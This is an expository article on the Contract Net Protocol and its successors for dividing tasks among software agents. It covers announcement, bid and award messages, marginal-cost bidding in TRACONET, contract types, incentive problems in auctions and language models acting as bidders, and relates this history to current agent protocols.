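# The Contract Net Protocol and its successors: contracts between AI agents, and what current agent protocols leave out

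## The problem of matching tasks to agents

The Contract Net Protocol is a set of rules that computer programs use to divide work among themselves. A program with a task to hand out announces it, programs able to do the task submit bids, and the first program awards a contract to the bidder it rates highest. The Canadian computer scientist Reid Smith introduced the idea in *The Contract Net* (1977) and gave a full specification in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). The problem the protocol addresses has become practical again because companies now build agents on large language models and want them to exchange work with agents from other firms.

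In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses its own next step toward a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages and depend on one another's work. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) traces the field to the "distributed artificial intelligence" of the 1980s, which studied how independent programs could cooperate through negotiation. Smith wrote shortly before these terms became standard, and used "node" to mean a processor with its own memory and several specialised procedures, connected to the others only by a network.

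Putting one program in charge of sharing out the work, the obvious approach in such a system, breaks down as the system grows. That program has to track what every other program is doing, assign each task in turn, and make sure that nothing is done twice. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by Davis and Smith, explains that requests for decisions eventually reach the controlling machine faster than it can answer them, so the other machines stand idle. The whole system also stops if the controlling machine fails.

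Keeping every machine fully informed is no better, because constant updates would saturate the network. Computers produce bits faster than a network can carry them over any substantial distance. Constant updates would also defeat much of the purpose of dividing the problem, which is to let each program work on its own part and ignore the rest.

So each program acts on a partial view, and two programs may compete for the same resource, or repeat or undo each other's work. No program is told which subproblems affect which others, so it may have no way to identify the others it should consult. Davis and Smith described their answer to this as only a first step. They thought it workable because the problems that AI researchers usually attack tend to split into parts that each affect only a few others, so each program needs to communicate with only a few others. The parts also have to be fairly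 large, because handing out a single addition would take more effort than doing it.

### The connection problem

A machine with a task has to find the most suitable idle machine to carry it out, and an idle machine has to find a suitable task. Smith called this the connection problem and divided it into two parts.

Matching tasks to agents is partly a problem of resource allocation, which means spreading the computing load. If some machines have long queues while others are idle, adding machines speeds up the work less than it should.

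The other part is what Smith called focus, which means choosing which tasks are worth doing and by what method. Focus matters most for problems that have no well-defined solution procedure, which are the problems AI researchers typically worked on. A program searching for a solution to such a problem generates many tasks, and many of them lead nowhere. Several procedures may apply to each task, with no reliable way to tell in advance which is best. There can be more combinations of task and procedure than any collection of machines could work through. A system could therefore balance its load perfectly and still fail because every processor was busy with useless work.

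Davis and Smith based their approach on how human experts divide a large job when none of them is in total control. An expert splits up a task that is too big and looks for someone with the right skill when they lack it themselves. If they know the right colleague, they ask directly. Otherwise, they describe the task to the whole group, hear from those who are free and think they can do it, and pick one. The two then deal with each other directly until the work is finished.

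In this arrangement, the volunteer decides whether the task is worth taking, and the person with the task decides whether the volunteer is suitable. Either can also wait if nothing currently on offer is good enough. Davis and Smith regarded the option to wait as a real departure from earlier AI systems, which typically took the best choice available at the time, however poor.

### Bidding in the Distributed Computing System

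Computers had already bid for work in the Distributed Computing System (DCS), a timesharing system built at the University of California, Irvine, in the 1970s. Many users at terminals shared a few small machines as if they were one. Farber (1970) had proposed the system in *A Distributed Computer System* as a cheaper and more reliable alternative to a single large computer.

In the original plan, a scheduler program would assign work without any bidding. The scheduler, which could run on any idle processor, would take the highest-priority process (a program to be run) from a central queue. It would then consult central records to see which processors could run that process, and pick the one whose current work had the lowest priority.

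*Experience with the Distributed Computer System (DCS)* (Mockapetris and Farber, 1978) describes the finished system, a small one with three identical 16-bit minicomputers on a ring-shaped data line that carried about two million bits a second. Processes communicated only by messages, so a process could ignore which machine its partner was running on. In one example, a user types a command to list a text file on the terminal. The system turns this into a request to create a process with at least 30K of memory, then loads the program and starts it.

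The DCS used simple bidding to decide which machine should take a process. Smith summarised the method from papers that the Irvine group had published in 1972 and 1973. A request for quotation contained only the name of the process and the amount of memory it needed, and a bid gave the amount of spare memory on a machine. A machine could refuse an award, and the system notarised each contract centrally. Smith dropped both the right to refuse and the central notarisation, mainly to save messages. He also let the program handing out a task accept a satisfactory bid before the bidding deadline, and reported that this made the average negotiation shorter than in the DCS.

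Smith's main objection was to the content of the messages. Machines differ in more than spare memory, and for many tasks other differences matter more. His test case was a simulated network of sensors and processors that tracked vehicles across a wide area. A processor that needed sensor data selected sensors of different types that were well spread over its territory, while a sensor node selected the nearest processor to keep communication easy. The amount of free memory was not a measure of either criterion, and the two kinds of node used different criteria. Smith raised a similar objection to giving each task a single priority number, which works only if every node agrees on what is important and importance can be reduced to one quantity.

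This criticism concerns the scheme's generality and does not show that the DCS allocated its own work badly. Comparing spare memory is sensible when the machines are identical and memory is scarce. But a bid based on spare memory helps with only the first half of the connection problem. It identifies a machine with room for the task, but does not help to judge whether the task is worth running or which of several methods suits it.

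### What a protocol fixes

A protocol is an agreed set of rules that specify which kinds of message exist, what each must contain, and when a participant may send it. Smith distinguished low-level protocols, which move bits reliably between machines regardless of what they mean, from high-level protocols, which give the bits a meaning. A high-level protocol therefore helps a designer decide what messages the machines should send each other once the channel works.

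The contract net is a protocol of the second kind. For instance, it requires a task announcement to include a field for the conditions a bidder must meet, but does not specify those conditions. For a sensing task, they might be that the bidder has a sensor and is in a certain area. Smith conceded that filling in such fields for a particular application remained difficult and was left to the user.

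The protocol also does not specify how agents decide whether to bid or how they rank bids. In Smith's simulator, users could write up to eleven procedures for each type of task, including ones for ranking announcements, deciding whether to bid, ranking bids, and responding to a refusal. The simulator supplied default behaviour for most of them. Two systems could therefore follow the protocol exactly and still differ greatly in how well they shared out work.

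The protocol leaves some choices to its users so that it can serve more than one application, but it fixes the message formats so that newcomers can take part. A new node that knows the formats and the common vocabulary can join a contract net by listening to announcements and bidding on them, without being registered first. It is harder to decide whether the protocol should also set cost limits and rules of conduct or leave them to its users, and people now dispute this about current standards.

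### Agents built on language models

A large language model is trained on huge quantities of text and can interpret instructions and produce text in reply. In a language-model agent, the model chooses the program's next step and can call tools or other agents. Such an agent can work from a task written in ordinary English, whereas Smith's nodes needed a formal vocabulary that a programmer extended by hand for each new application. Petrova and colleagues argue that language models removed the main obstacle to the older vision of a web full of cooperating agents. In their view, the individual agents had lacked the general reasoning ability to be worth connecting, and the network had never been the bottleneck.

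A token is the unit in which a language model's input and output are counted, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a token count roughly measures both the work an agent has done and what its principal will be charged. Tokens are a more awkward resource than the memory that DCS machines bid, because they can't be recovered after use the way memory can when a process ends. An agent that plans its steps as it goes may also have no good estimate at the start of how many tokens it will need.

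Two open protocols now connect these agents to outside systems. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give language-model applications a common way to use external tools and data sources, whichever company supplies them. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and hand each other tasks over the web.

Judging by publications, far more people are building on these protocols than worked on the earlier ones. Petrova and colleagues searched an index of computer-science works for "FIPA ACL" and "agent communication language", phrases that mark the older research on how agents should communicate. Their use peaked at about 44 works per 100,000 in 2003, while "agentic AI" reached about 807 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the difference because "agentic AI" is a much looser phrase,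 but many of today's designers may well have never read the older work.

### Three meanings of "contract"

Davis and Smith defined a contract as an explicit agreement between the node that generates a task, called the manager, and the node that executes it, called the contractor. A node can hold both roles, since a contractor that passes on part of its task becomes the manager for that part.

Davis and Smith could leave the definition this minimal because they explicitly assumed that their nodes formed a single system, built from scratch for a single purpose, and were entirely willing to accommodate one another. They contrasted this with networks of machines that already have other jobs, where cooperation is a compromise between parties whose wishes may conflict, and designers have to think about access and protection. Agents that meet over the web are often closer to that second case. Each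 may have a different principal, and a principal who pays for an agent's work has an interest in what the agent spends and what the other side owes.

Suppose a manufacturer's agent gives another firm's agent a repair manual to translate. In Smith's sense, the contract between them is the agreement that the second agent, and no other, will do the translation. A contract in this sense solves the connection problem.

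A contract can also mean a limit on the resources a task may use, such as a maximum of two million tokens and a six o'clock cutoff. This kind of limit does not really require a second party, since the manufacturer could impose the same one on its own agents.

In the remaining sense, which is closest to the legal one, a contract is a set of obligations whose breach has consequences. The translating agent must deliver a complete manual and must not pass the text to anyone else. If it breaches either obligation, its principal might forfeit a payment, or the agent might lose access to further work.

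The sections below follow all three senses, since an agent can easily satisfy one without satisfying the others. It can stay within its budget and deliver nothing, or deliver an excellent translation at ten times the agreed cost. Smith's protocol covers the first sense fully and the others only slightly. In one example announcement from Davis and Smith, the manager asks bidders to estimate their completion time, but nothing in the protocol holds the winner to the estimate. Bids are binding in Smith's version, so a node that wins several tasks at once must accept them all. Yet none of the ten message types in the specification imposes a penalty on a contractor that fails. The manager detects the failure, announces the task again and awards it to another node.

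## Announcement, bid and award in the original protocol

A node in a contract net starts a negotiation when it has a task to pass on, usually part of a larger task it has split up. It becomes the manager for that task and normally sends a task announcement to every node in the net, a chosen group or a single node. Smith wanted managers to address announcements only to suitable nodes when they could identify them, because other nodes could then discard the message after reading only the address.

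A task announcement has four main slots, or labelled spaces for information about the task:

- The eligibility specification lists the conditions a node must meet before it may bid. A manager needs it when it can describe suitable nodes but does not know which nodes they are.
- The task abstraction is a brief description, just long enough for a node to rank the task against others on offer. Only the winner receives the full details.
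- The bid specification lists what the manager wants to know about a bidder. It makes bids comparable and also keeps them short, since bidders leave out everything else.
- The expiration time is the deadline for bids. Little depends on it, because a late bid means at worst that the manager chose from a poorer field.

Each node that receives an announcement checks whether it is eligible and, if so, adds the task to a ranked list. CNET, the program in which Smith simulated the protocol, put the newest announcement first unless the user supplied a better rule, because other nodes had probably already won the older tasks. A node keeps ranking announcements while it works on something else, but it can bid only when idle. Each time a new announcement arrives or a deadline on its list comes up, an idle node can bid on the most attractive task or wait for a better one.

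A bid describes the capabilities that the manager asked about. It can also list things the bidder needs for the work but lacks, such as a program for analysing a signal. The manager must be able to send these in a message, so a node can ask for a program but not a sensor. This lets an idle node take on work that nobody had prepared it for. By default, CNET preferred the bidder that asked for the least.

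The manager ranks bids as they come in and can award the contract as soon as a bid is satisfactory. If the deadline passes without an award, the manager can take the best bid it has or announce the task again, either at once or after a wait. The award message contains the data the contractor needs to begin and any programs the contractor asked for.

### The sensing example

Smith illustrated these messages with the simulated vehicle-tracking network, whose hierarchy of contracts Davis and Smith describe. A monitor node at the top awards contracts for mapping traffic in separate areas. The area contractors award contracts for grouping related signals, and the group contractors award contracts for the signal task, which is to collect raw sensor data and extract features such as frequency and strength. Node 25, the manager in the example, is therefore also a contractor for the node above it.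 It can process signals but has no sensors. The main contents of its exchange with node 42, which has three sensors, are as follows.

| Message | Slot | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, node 25 to all nodes | Task abstraction | Signal task; manager at 47°N, 17°E |
| | Eligibility specification | Must have a sensor and be in area A |
| | Bid specification | Position; name and type of every sensor |
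| | Expiration time | 17:30 GMT, 28 February 1979 |
| Bid, node 42 to node 25 | Node abstraction | At 62°N, 9°W; sensors S1 and S2 of type S, sensor T1 of type T |
| Award, node 25 to node 42 | Task specification | Use sensors S1 and S2 |

The coordinates are evidently placeholders, since they put the manager in western Hungary and the sensors in the sea near the Faroe Islands.

Node 42 receives announcements from several managers and prefers the nearest. It waits until just before that manager's deadline, in case a closer one announces a task, and then bids. Node 25, the manager, needs a varied set of sensors spread over its area, so the value of each bid depends on the others. It takes two of node 42's three sensors, presumably because it has enough type T sensors from elsewhere.

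The two nodes don't need to agree on what makes a good match. Node 42 needs only the manager's position for its ranking, which the announcement provides. Node 25 ranks on different facts, which it gets from the bid. Davis and Smith call this negotiation and give it three features: information passes in both directions, each party judges that information from its own point of view, and a contract requires each to select the other.

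The programming methods of the time let only one side choose. In an ordinary procedure call, the programmer names the procedure to run. PLANNER, an AI programming language of the early 1970s, let the calling program describe a goal and reject unsuitable procedures one at a time, but the procedures could not choose their caller. With a shared task list, idle processors pick their own tasks, but the processor that posted a task cannot choose which one takes it.

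In this kind of negotiation, a manager cannot make a counteroffer and a bidder cannot propose a different task. Davis and Smith were still exploring a version in which nodes would also negotiate over what to do.

The bids can still affect how a manager divides the work. The monitor node asks potential area contractors for their positions and draws the boundaries between areas only after reading their bids. The same program can therefore set up networks of many sizes and layouts, although Davis and Smith thought that several thousand area contractors might need another level in the hierarchy.

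Mutual selection does not guarantee a good overall allocation. In an example from Davis and Smith, managers A and B each receive bids from nodes X and Y. A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Assigning X to B and Y to A would give a total rating of 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the reverse, but neither manager can see the other's ratings. In the 1980 protocol, where bids are binding, both managers may award their tasks to X, their preferred node, which must then do them one after the other while Y is idle.

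To avoid imperfect matching, managers would have to exchange a large amount of information before every award, which would bring back the delays and crowded channels that distributed control was meant to prevent. Davis and Smith accepted the imperfect matching and reported that it had not seriously degraded performance in their experiments so far, though they had run only a few.

### Reports and termination

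A new contract waits in the contractor's queue until the contractor is free. The contractor can split the task and announce the parts as subcontracts. If it has to wait for a result, it suspends the main task and works on another contract from its queue. If the parts must be done in order, it announces each part only after the earlier ones are complete.

The contractor sends results in reports. A final report marks the end of the task, while an interim report contains a partial result. Interim reports let a manager ask for results one at a time. The contractor sends an interim report, suspends the task, and resumes only after the manager tells it to in an information message.

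A manager can also end a contract early by sending a termination message. The contractor must then stop work and terminate its outstanding subcontracts, and so on down through every level. This is useful in a search, where one success can make much of the other work pointless. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, demonstrated termination with the puzzle of placing N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another.

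The first processor creates N boards, each with a queen in a different row of the first column, and announces the job of completing each board. Each winner makes a new board for every legal placement of a queen in the second column and announces those boards, and the process repeats for each remaining column. Any idle processor can do the work, so the manager awards each contract to the first bidder, or to the first that already has the necessary program. A contractor reports either failure or success, and includes the completed board if it succeeded. Once a manager has enough solutions, it terminates the contracts below it and reports to its own manager, which can do the same. Whole branches of the search can therefore stop before a report reaches the first processor.

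In the 1980 specification, a termination message contains only the names of the contracts to end. The manager gives no reason and owes nothing for the work already done. This does no harm when all the processors are solving the same puzzle, but it is a problem when the contractor has its own principal. Later researchers studied what a party should pay for leaving a contract early.

### When the usual sequence does not work

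An announcement may receive no bids because all the eligible nodes are busy, because an idle node ranked the task too low, or because no node meets the conditions. Repeating the announcement can help in the first two cases but not in the third, and a manager that receives no bids cannot tell which case applies.

Smith therefore added immediate-response bids. The manager asks nodes to answer at once, either with a normal bid or by reporting that they are busy, are ineligible or have ranked the task low. If they are all busy, it waits and tries again. If they are all ineligible, it can loosen the eligibility conditions. If they all ranked the task low, it can wait for them to finish the tasks they ranked higher, or do the task itself when it has time. These replies add traffic, so a manager normally repeats the ordinary announcement first and asks for them only if it still gets no bids.

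A manager that already knows which node should do a task can skip the announcement and bidding and send that node a directed award. Because the node has not bid, it has the right to refuse, which ordinary bidders do not. It replies with an acceptance or with a refusal that gives a reason, such as being ineligible or having no procedures for this type of task. In CNET, an eligible node with the right procedures accepted by default. If the node refused, the manager announced the task.

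When nearly every node in the net is busy, most task announcements go unanswered and fill the channel. Idle nodes are then scarcer than tasks, so it makes more sense for the idle nodes to advertise. An idle node sends a "node available" message describing the tasks it would accept, its own capabilities, and how long the offer is valid. A manager with unassigned tasks checks that a task meets the node's conditions and that the node meets the task's conditions. If both conditions are met, the manager sends the node a directed award, so both sides have still made a selection.

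If several of its tasks matched a volunteer, a CNET manager offered the oldest, which was the least likely to find a contractor in the usual way. If several volunteers matched a task, it chose the newest, which was the least likely to have found work already. Each node used a method Smith called rudimentary to decide whether to bid or advertise, based on how its own recent announcements had fared.

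### What the bidding rules cost

Smith described the choices behind ordinary bidding as tentative. An idle node may submit at most one bid at each opportunity, but another opportunity may arise before the first manager has decided, so the node can have several bids outstanding and win several contracts. Because bids are binding, it queues all the contracts it wins and works through them in the order they arrived, even if other nodes are idle.

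A right of refusal would prevent such pile-ups, but it would add at least one message to every contract, and many more if several bidders refused in turn. Limiting each node to one outstanding bid would avoid those messages but waste time, because a node would have to stay idle until the deadline and then start again if it lost.

Notifying losing bidders promptly would shorten the wait, but only for contracts that managers award before the deadline. It would also add many messages when each task has several bidders. In Smith's version, managers don't notify losing bidders, which does little harm as long as those bidders can bid elsewhere in the meantime. Only idle nodes bid, which further reduces traffic and makes a node less likely to commit to far more work than it can do.

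Queuing contracts in order of arrival can also leave an urgent task stuck behind a trivial one, because CNET nodes do not interrupt one job for another. Smith thought interruptions would be useful, but the nodes would first need a shared way to express what justifies one. He was still working on this.

### How many messages a contract takes

Suppose a net has n nodes, including the manager, and b of them bid on a single task. If the manager can broadcast, it sends one announcement, receives b bids, sends one award and receives one final report, a total of b + 3 messages. If it has to contact each node separately, the announcement takes n − 1 messages and the total rises to n + b + 1. These counts exclude interim reports and low-level delivery receipts.

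| Procedure | Broadcast | Point-to-point | With n = 100, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiation | b + 3 | n + b + 1 | 13 or 111 |
| Same, and the winner must confirm | b + 4 | n + b + 2 | 14 or 112 |
| Same as ordinary, and losers are told | 2b + 2 | n + 2b | 22 or 120 |
| Every other node must answer at once | n + 2 | 2n | 102 or 200 |
| Directed contract, accepted | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When a manager broadcasts an announcement, the total number of messages depends on how many nodes bid, which is why the protocol has so many ways to discourage pointless bids. If the manager has to message each node separately, the total depends mainly on the size of the net, so it saves the most messages by narrowing its list of recipients before announcing the task. This is normally the case for agents that reach each other over the web, because they have no shared radio channel. Awarding a task early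 saves time but few messages, because the other nodes don't know it has been awarded and may still bid on it.

Whether the traffic is worthwhile depends on the size of the task. Smith worked this out for an exhaustive search in which every position leads to k further positions, down to a depth of d levels. Let P be the number of positions that the search must generate. Let C be the time needed to hand a position to another processor, divided by the time needed to generate one. Compared with a single processor, the distributed search is faster by a factor of roughly

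$$S = \frac{P}{k d + (d-1)\,C}$$

The numerator is the work a single processor would do alone. The denominator is the time the distributed search takes to reach its last position, and consists of kd steps of generating positions plus d − 1 handovers.

With three branches at each position and six levels, P is 1,092. If handing over a position takes no time, the search runs about 61 times faster than on one processor. The speedup is about 47 if a handover takes as long as generating a position, 16 if it takes ten times as long, and about 2 if it takes a hundred times as long. If it takes more than about 215 times as long, the distributed search is slower than a single processor. The formula assumes that a free processor is always available and that handovers never slow each other down, so a real system would reach this point sooner.

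Negotiation can also be worth the extra messages if it finds a better contractor. *Experiments with Protocols for Service Negotiation* (Bădică and Scafeş, 2011) simulated a manager choosing among 100 contractors, half of which, on average, could do the job. Assigning the task to contractors at random until one succeeded took about four messages on average, at two messages per attempt. A later version of the contract net, standardised by an organisation called FIPA, also sends losing bidders an answer. It took about 250 messages when half the contractors were busy.

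The random method gave the manager a result worth about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bădică and Scafeş found that the contract net did much better. Under their rules, about 25 contractors would make an offer in this case, and the best of 25 random offers is worth about 0.96 on average. Comparing offers was bound to help because the simulation spread the offers' values evenly over the scale and deducted nothing for messages. Among nearly identical contractors, the extra 246 messages would improve the result by almost nothing.

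The messages now add very little overhead to the work. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) measured a protocol that language-model agents use to delegate tasks, and found that adding contract terms increased a task message from 972 to 1,497 bytes. Checking the deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second, while a call to a language model took between half a second and five seconds.

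Such agents are likely to use most of a negotiation's tokens on reading and deciding. Suppose each of the 99 other agents in a net of 100 uses 1,000 tokens to read an announcement and consider a bid. The net then uses 99,000 tokens before anyone starts work, which could easily be more than the task itself requires. An eligibility specification reduces this total if ordinary code can check it without calling the model, but broadcasting does not, because every recipient still has to read the message.

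### What the design assumes and leaves out

The protocol needs problems that split into large, fairly independent tasks, but it does not help with the splitting. Davis and Smith remarked that people can easily tell afterwards whether a problem was divided well but have few principles for dividing one well. They had also not yet adequately studied problems in which nodes must compare partial results as they work, for instance because each node's data are ambiguous on their own.

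The protocol also depends on Davis and Smith's assumption that nodes are willing to cooperate. Node 25 can rely on node 42's description of its own sensors, and a node that reports being busy is busy. Self-interested bidders might gain by misreporting their sensors or their availability, and the protocol cannot check either.

The original protocol also has no rules about price. A user could add a term for cost to the vocabulary and have managers ask for it in the bid specification, just as they can ask for an estimated completion time. But the protocol offers no method for calculating that cost or for deciding when a task is worth taking at that cost. In 1993 Sandholm observed that the protocol had left the bidding and awarding decisions undefined, and proposed basing them on marginal cost, the amount one more task adds to an agent's total cost.

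The protocol also does not limit what a contractor may consume. The expiration time in an announcement applies only to the bidding. The contractor's record of each contract has fields for the contract's name, the manager, the nodes that should receive reports, related contractors, the task, the results and any subcontracts, but none for a budget, a completion date or a penalty for exceeding either. A contractor can award any number of subcontracts, with no limit on the total resources they use. The manager can terminate the contract if it learns of excessive consumption, but the protocol does not require reports to include what the work has consumed.

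## How bids are priced and whether they can be believed

Node 42 in Smith's sensor network won its contract by describing its position and sensors. Companies that trade work with one another need a measure that fits any kind of task, and they are unlikely to share their accounts to get one. Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, instead had agents bid a price equal to their marginal cost.

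Let c(T) be what it costs an agent to carry out a set of tasks T in the cheapest way. For an agent that holds T, taking on a new set N adds

$$c_{\text{add}}(N) = c(T \cup N) - c(T)$$

to its costs. If N is already among the agent's tasks, handing it over saves

$$c_{\text{rem}}(N) = c(T) - c(T \setminus N)$$

A contract benefits both sides if the price is more than the work adds to the contractor's costs and less than the manager saves by handing the work over. Neither side has to reveal its routes or wages, and each can calculate its costs in its own way.

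### Trading deliveries in TRACONET

Sandholm built this rule into TRACONET (Transportation Cooperation Net), in which dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries. Each centre serves certain factories with its own vehicles, but the centres' areas overlap, so another company's truck may already be driving past a customer.

A centre first plans routes for its own deliveries. It then picks a delivery that ends in another centre's area, estimates what it would save by not making it, and announces the delivery with that saving as the maximum price. The announcement goes only to centres that cover the destination. Each of them bids its marginal cost of making the delivery if that is below the maximum price. After a fixed time, the announcing centre, or manager, takes the cheapest bid if it is still below the saving, which may have changed with the manager's own routes.

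Marginal cost is hard to calculate. Finding the cheapest routes takes time that grows exponentially with the number of deliveries, so TRACONET added each new delivery to the existing routes without rearranging the others. A centre with several outstanding bids also doesn't know which deliveries it will win. It can bid safely, at the highest marginal cost that any combination of wins could produce, or opportunistically, at the lowest. TRACONET's centres assumed that they would win none of their other bids. Bids were binding, so a centre sometimes had to accept a delivery at a loss.

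Sandholm tested the system on a week of real data covering 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Each centre ran on its own workstation and repeated its cycle of bidding, awarding and announcing 100 to 200 times in half an hour. Reported savings in transport costs ranged from 5% to 17%. Sandholm compared the results with starting routes from a quick planning method, so the savings measure how much trading improved those routes, not how close the result came to the best possible plan.

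In one pair of runs, Sandholm compared centres that could have many announcements and bids open at once with centres limited to one of each. Costs took more cycles to fall under the limit, but they fell steadily for every centre. Without it, individual centres sometimes became worse off for a while because they had priced contracts wrongly.

The busier version also became congested. Before bidding, a centre had to check that it could still make all its deliveries if it won every outstanding bid. This check took longer with each bid it had sent, and announcements kept arriving in the meantime. Sandholm therefore had bidders ignore announcements older than a set limit. Managers also sent losing bidders a notice, which Smith had left out, so that each centre knew which of its bids it might still have to honour.

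### When selling one task at a time fails

Suppose two carriers deliver along a straight road, the west carrier from a depot at 0 and the east carrier from a depot at 10. A round trip costs twice the distance from the depot to the farthest stop. The west carrier has deliveries at 6 and 7, which together cost it 14. The east carrier has none.

| Delivery offered to the east carrier | West carrier saves | East carrier's added cost | Outcome |
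|---|---|---|---|
| At 6 only | 0 | 8 | No price suits both |
| At 7 only | 2 | 6 | No price suits both |
| At 6 and 7 together | 14 | 8 | Any price from 8 to 14 works |

Giving up the delivery at 6 saves the west carrier nothing, because its van passes that point on the way to 7. Giving up the delivery at 7 shortens the trip only slightly. Carriers that trade one delivery at a time are therefore stuck at a total cost of 14, although the east carrier could make all the deliveries for 8.

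One version of TRACONET partly remedied this by pairing a delivery with its neighbour on the route if removing both would save more than a set multiple of what removing the first alone would save. In the example, removing the delivery at 7 saves 2 and removing both saves 14, so the rule would pair the two deliveries if the multiple were below 7.

Sandholm later divided contracts into four types. An "original" contract moves one task from one agent to another, and a cluster contract moves several at once, as in the last row of the table.

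A swap contract exchanges one task for another. Suppose the west carrier holds a parcel for 8 and the east carrier holds one for 3, at a total cost of 16 + 14 = 30. Each van has room for only one parcel, so neither carrier can simply take on the other's, but exchanging them cuts the total to 6 + 4 = 10.

A multi-agent contract involves at least three agents. For example, three carriers stand in a circle, each with a full van. Each can deliver its own parcel for 10, the parcel of the carrier on its right for 5, and the remaining parcel for 20. If any two swap, one carrier's cost falls by 5 and the other's rises by 10, so no pair will trade. If all three pass their parcels to the left at once, the total cost falls from 30 to 15.

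Sandholm proved that none of the four types makes another redundant, and that agents using all four separately can still get stuck at an allocation that isn't the cheapest overall. They always reach the cheapest allocation if a single contract may combine the features of all four. Such a contract can move any tasks among any agents, so it can turn any allocation into any other in one step. Until the agents reach the cheapest allocation, moving to it would save money, and they can share the saving so that each gains, so a profitable contract always exists. Since every contract lowers the total cost and there are finitely many allocations, they must eventually reach the cheapest one, without accepting a temporary loss along the way.

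Profitable combined contracts are hard to find. Five carriers can divide twenty deliveries in about 95 trillion ways, and searching these for a profitable contract is much the same problem that a central planner would face. Limiting the size of contracts makes each one easier to find, but it can mean that a good allocation takes a very long series of contracts to reach, or can't be reached at all. Theorists have constructed cases in which k agents can make a change in one deal, but need exponentially many profitable deals if each is limited to k − 1 agents. If the limit is k − 2, no series of profitable deals can produce the change.

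### A weaker guarantee for teams of robots

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, finds a reasonable allocation within a limited time but does not guarantee the best one. They designed it for teams of robots or drones that can communicate only with their neighbours and have no manager to collect bids.

Each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It repeatedly adds the task that would most increase the value of its current plan, provided its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that task. Robots then exchange their records of the highest bids with their neighbours. A robot that has been outbid on a task drops it and every task it added afterwards, because it valued those later tasks assuming it would do the earlier one. It then fills its bundle again.

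Choi and colleagues proved that the robots settle on an allocation in which no two hold the same task. On a fixed network, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant robots. The allocation is worth at least half as much as the best possible one.

The proof requires that a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of other tasks it has taken on. The two deliveries on the straight road break this condition. For the east carrier, the delivery at position 7 costs 6 on its own but nothing extra once its van is going to position 6. So the guarantee doesn't cover the situations that call for cluster contracts. The proof also assumes that robots bid honestly, which is reasonable when one organisation owns them all.

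### Why a bidder might misstate its cost

Sandholm's rule specifies how an agent calculates its marginal cost but gives it no reason to bid that figure. In the Finnish test, the price of a contract was halfway between the manager's maximum and the contractor's bid. If the two carriers on the straight road are honest, the west carrier announces a maximum of 14, the east carrier bids 8, and the price is 11, so each gains 3.

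The east carrier can raise its gain to 5 by claiming its cost is 12, which raises the price to 13. The west carrier can likewise announce a maximum of 10, which lowers the price to 9 if the east carrier is honest. If both do this, the bid of 12 exceeds the maximum of 10, so there is no contract and they lose a combined saving of 6.

Sandholm noted that if the companies are competitors, it is more realistic for the manager to pay the contractor exactly what it bid. That would make the problem worse in this example, because the bidder learns from the announcement the most that the manager will pay. The east carrier could bid slightly less than 14.

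Competition limits this kind of overcharging. In *Contract Net Task Allocation*, Vidal justifies marginal-cost bids by arguing that prices eventually converge on marginal cost. But that argument applies to markets with many rounds and many sellers, and an agent that announces an unusual task may get only two bids.

A second-price auction removes the incentive to misstate the cost of a single task. It is often called a Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, the lowest bidder wins the task, and the manager pays it the second-lowest bid. If three carriers with costs of 8, 11 and 15 bid honestly, the first wins the task and receives 11.

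Bidding its true cost of 8 is at least as good for the first carrier as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. Bidding 10 would make no difference if the best rival bid is 11, and would lose it a profitable contract if that bid is 9. Bidding 6 would change the result only if the best rival bid is between 6 and 8, and the carrier would then win a task that pays less than it costs.

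The manager in the example pays 3 more than the work costs the winner. It can lower that price by cheating, since it alone sees the sealed bids and can invent a rival bid just above the lowest one. If only one carrier bids, the manager's own maximum replaces the second bid, and the manager gains by understating it. The bidders therefore need some way to check what the manager reports.

Bidding honestly also stops being the best strategy when a manager auctions related tasks one after another. Suppose the manager offers the delivery at 6 first and then the one at 7, which a rival will do for 5. If the east carrier wins the first delivery, the second costs it nothing extra, so it wins that too and earns 5. Otherwise the second would cost it 6, and it would lose to the rival. Winning the first auction is therefore worth an extra 5, so the carrier should bid 3 for a delivery that costs it 8.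 The manager can avoid this by auctioning both deliveries as a package, but it has to know which tasks belong together.

How much this matters depends on who owns the bidders. In *An Empirical Evaluation on the Suitability of Market-Based Mechanisms for Telematics Applications*, Gerber, Russ and Vierke compared the Vickrey auction with two other ways of assigning transport jobs to trucks, and distinguished between organisational settings. In one setting, the trucks all try to cut costs for a central coordinator, so they have no motive to mislead it.

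### Language models as bidders

An auction that rewards honesty helps only if bidders recognise that it does, and people often don't. In 1993, Kagel and Levin reported on laboratory second-price auctions, where the best bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Participants bid above that value 67% of the time and matched it only 27% of the time.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran similar auctions with language models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. Three copies of a model, instructed to maximise expected profit, bid against one another for an item. In the simplest version, each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, a figure drawn at random from 0 to 49. In a harder version, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that value. The table gives the average distance between the models' bids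 and the theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

| Model | Bidder knows its value | Bidder has a noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 32.3% |

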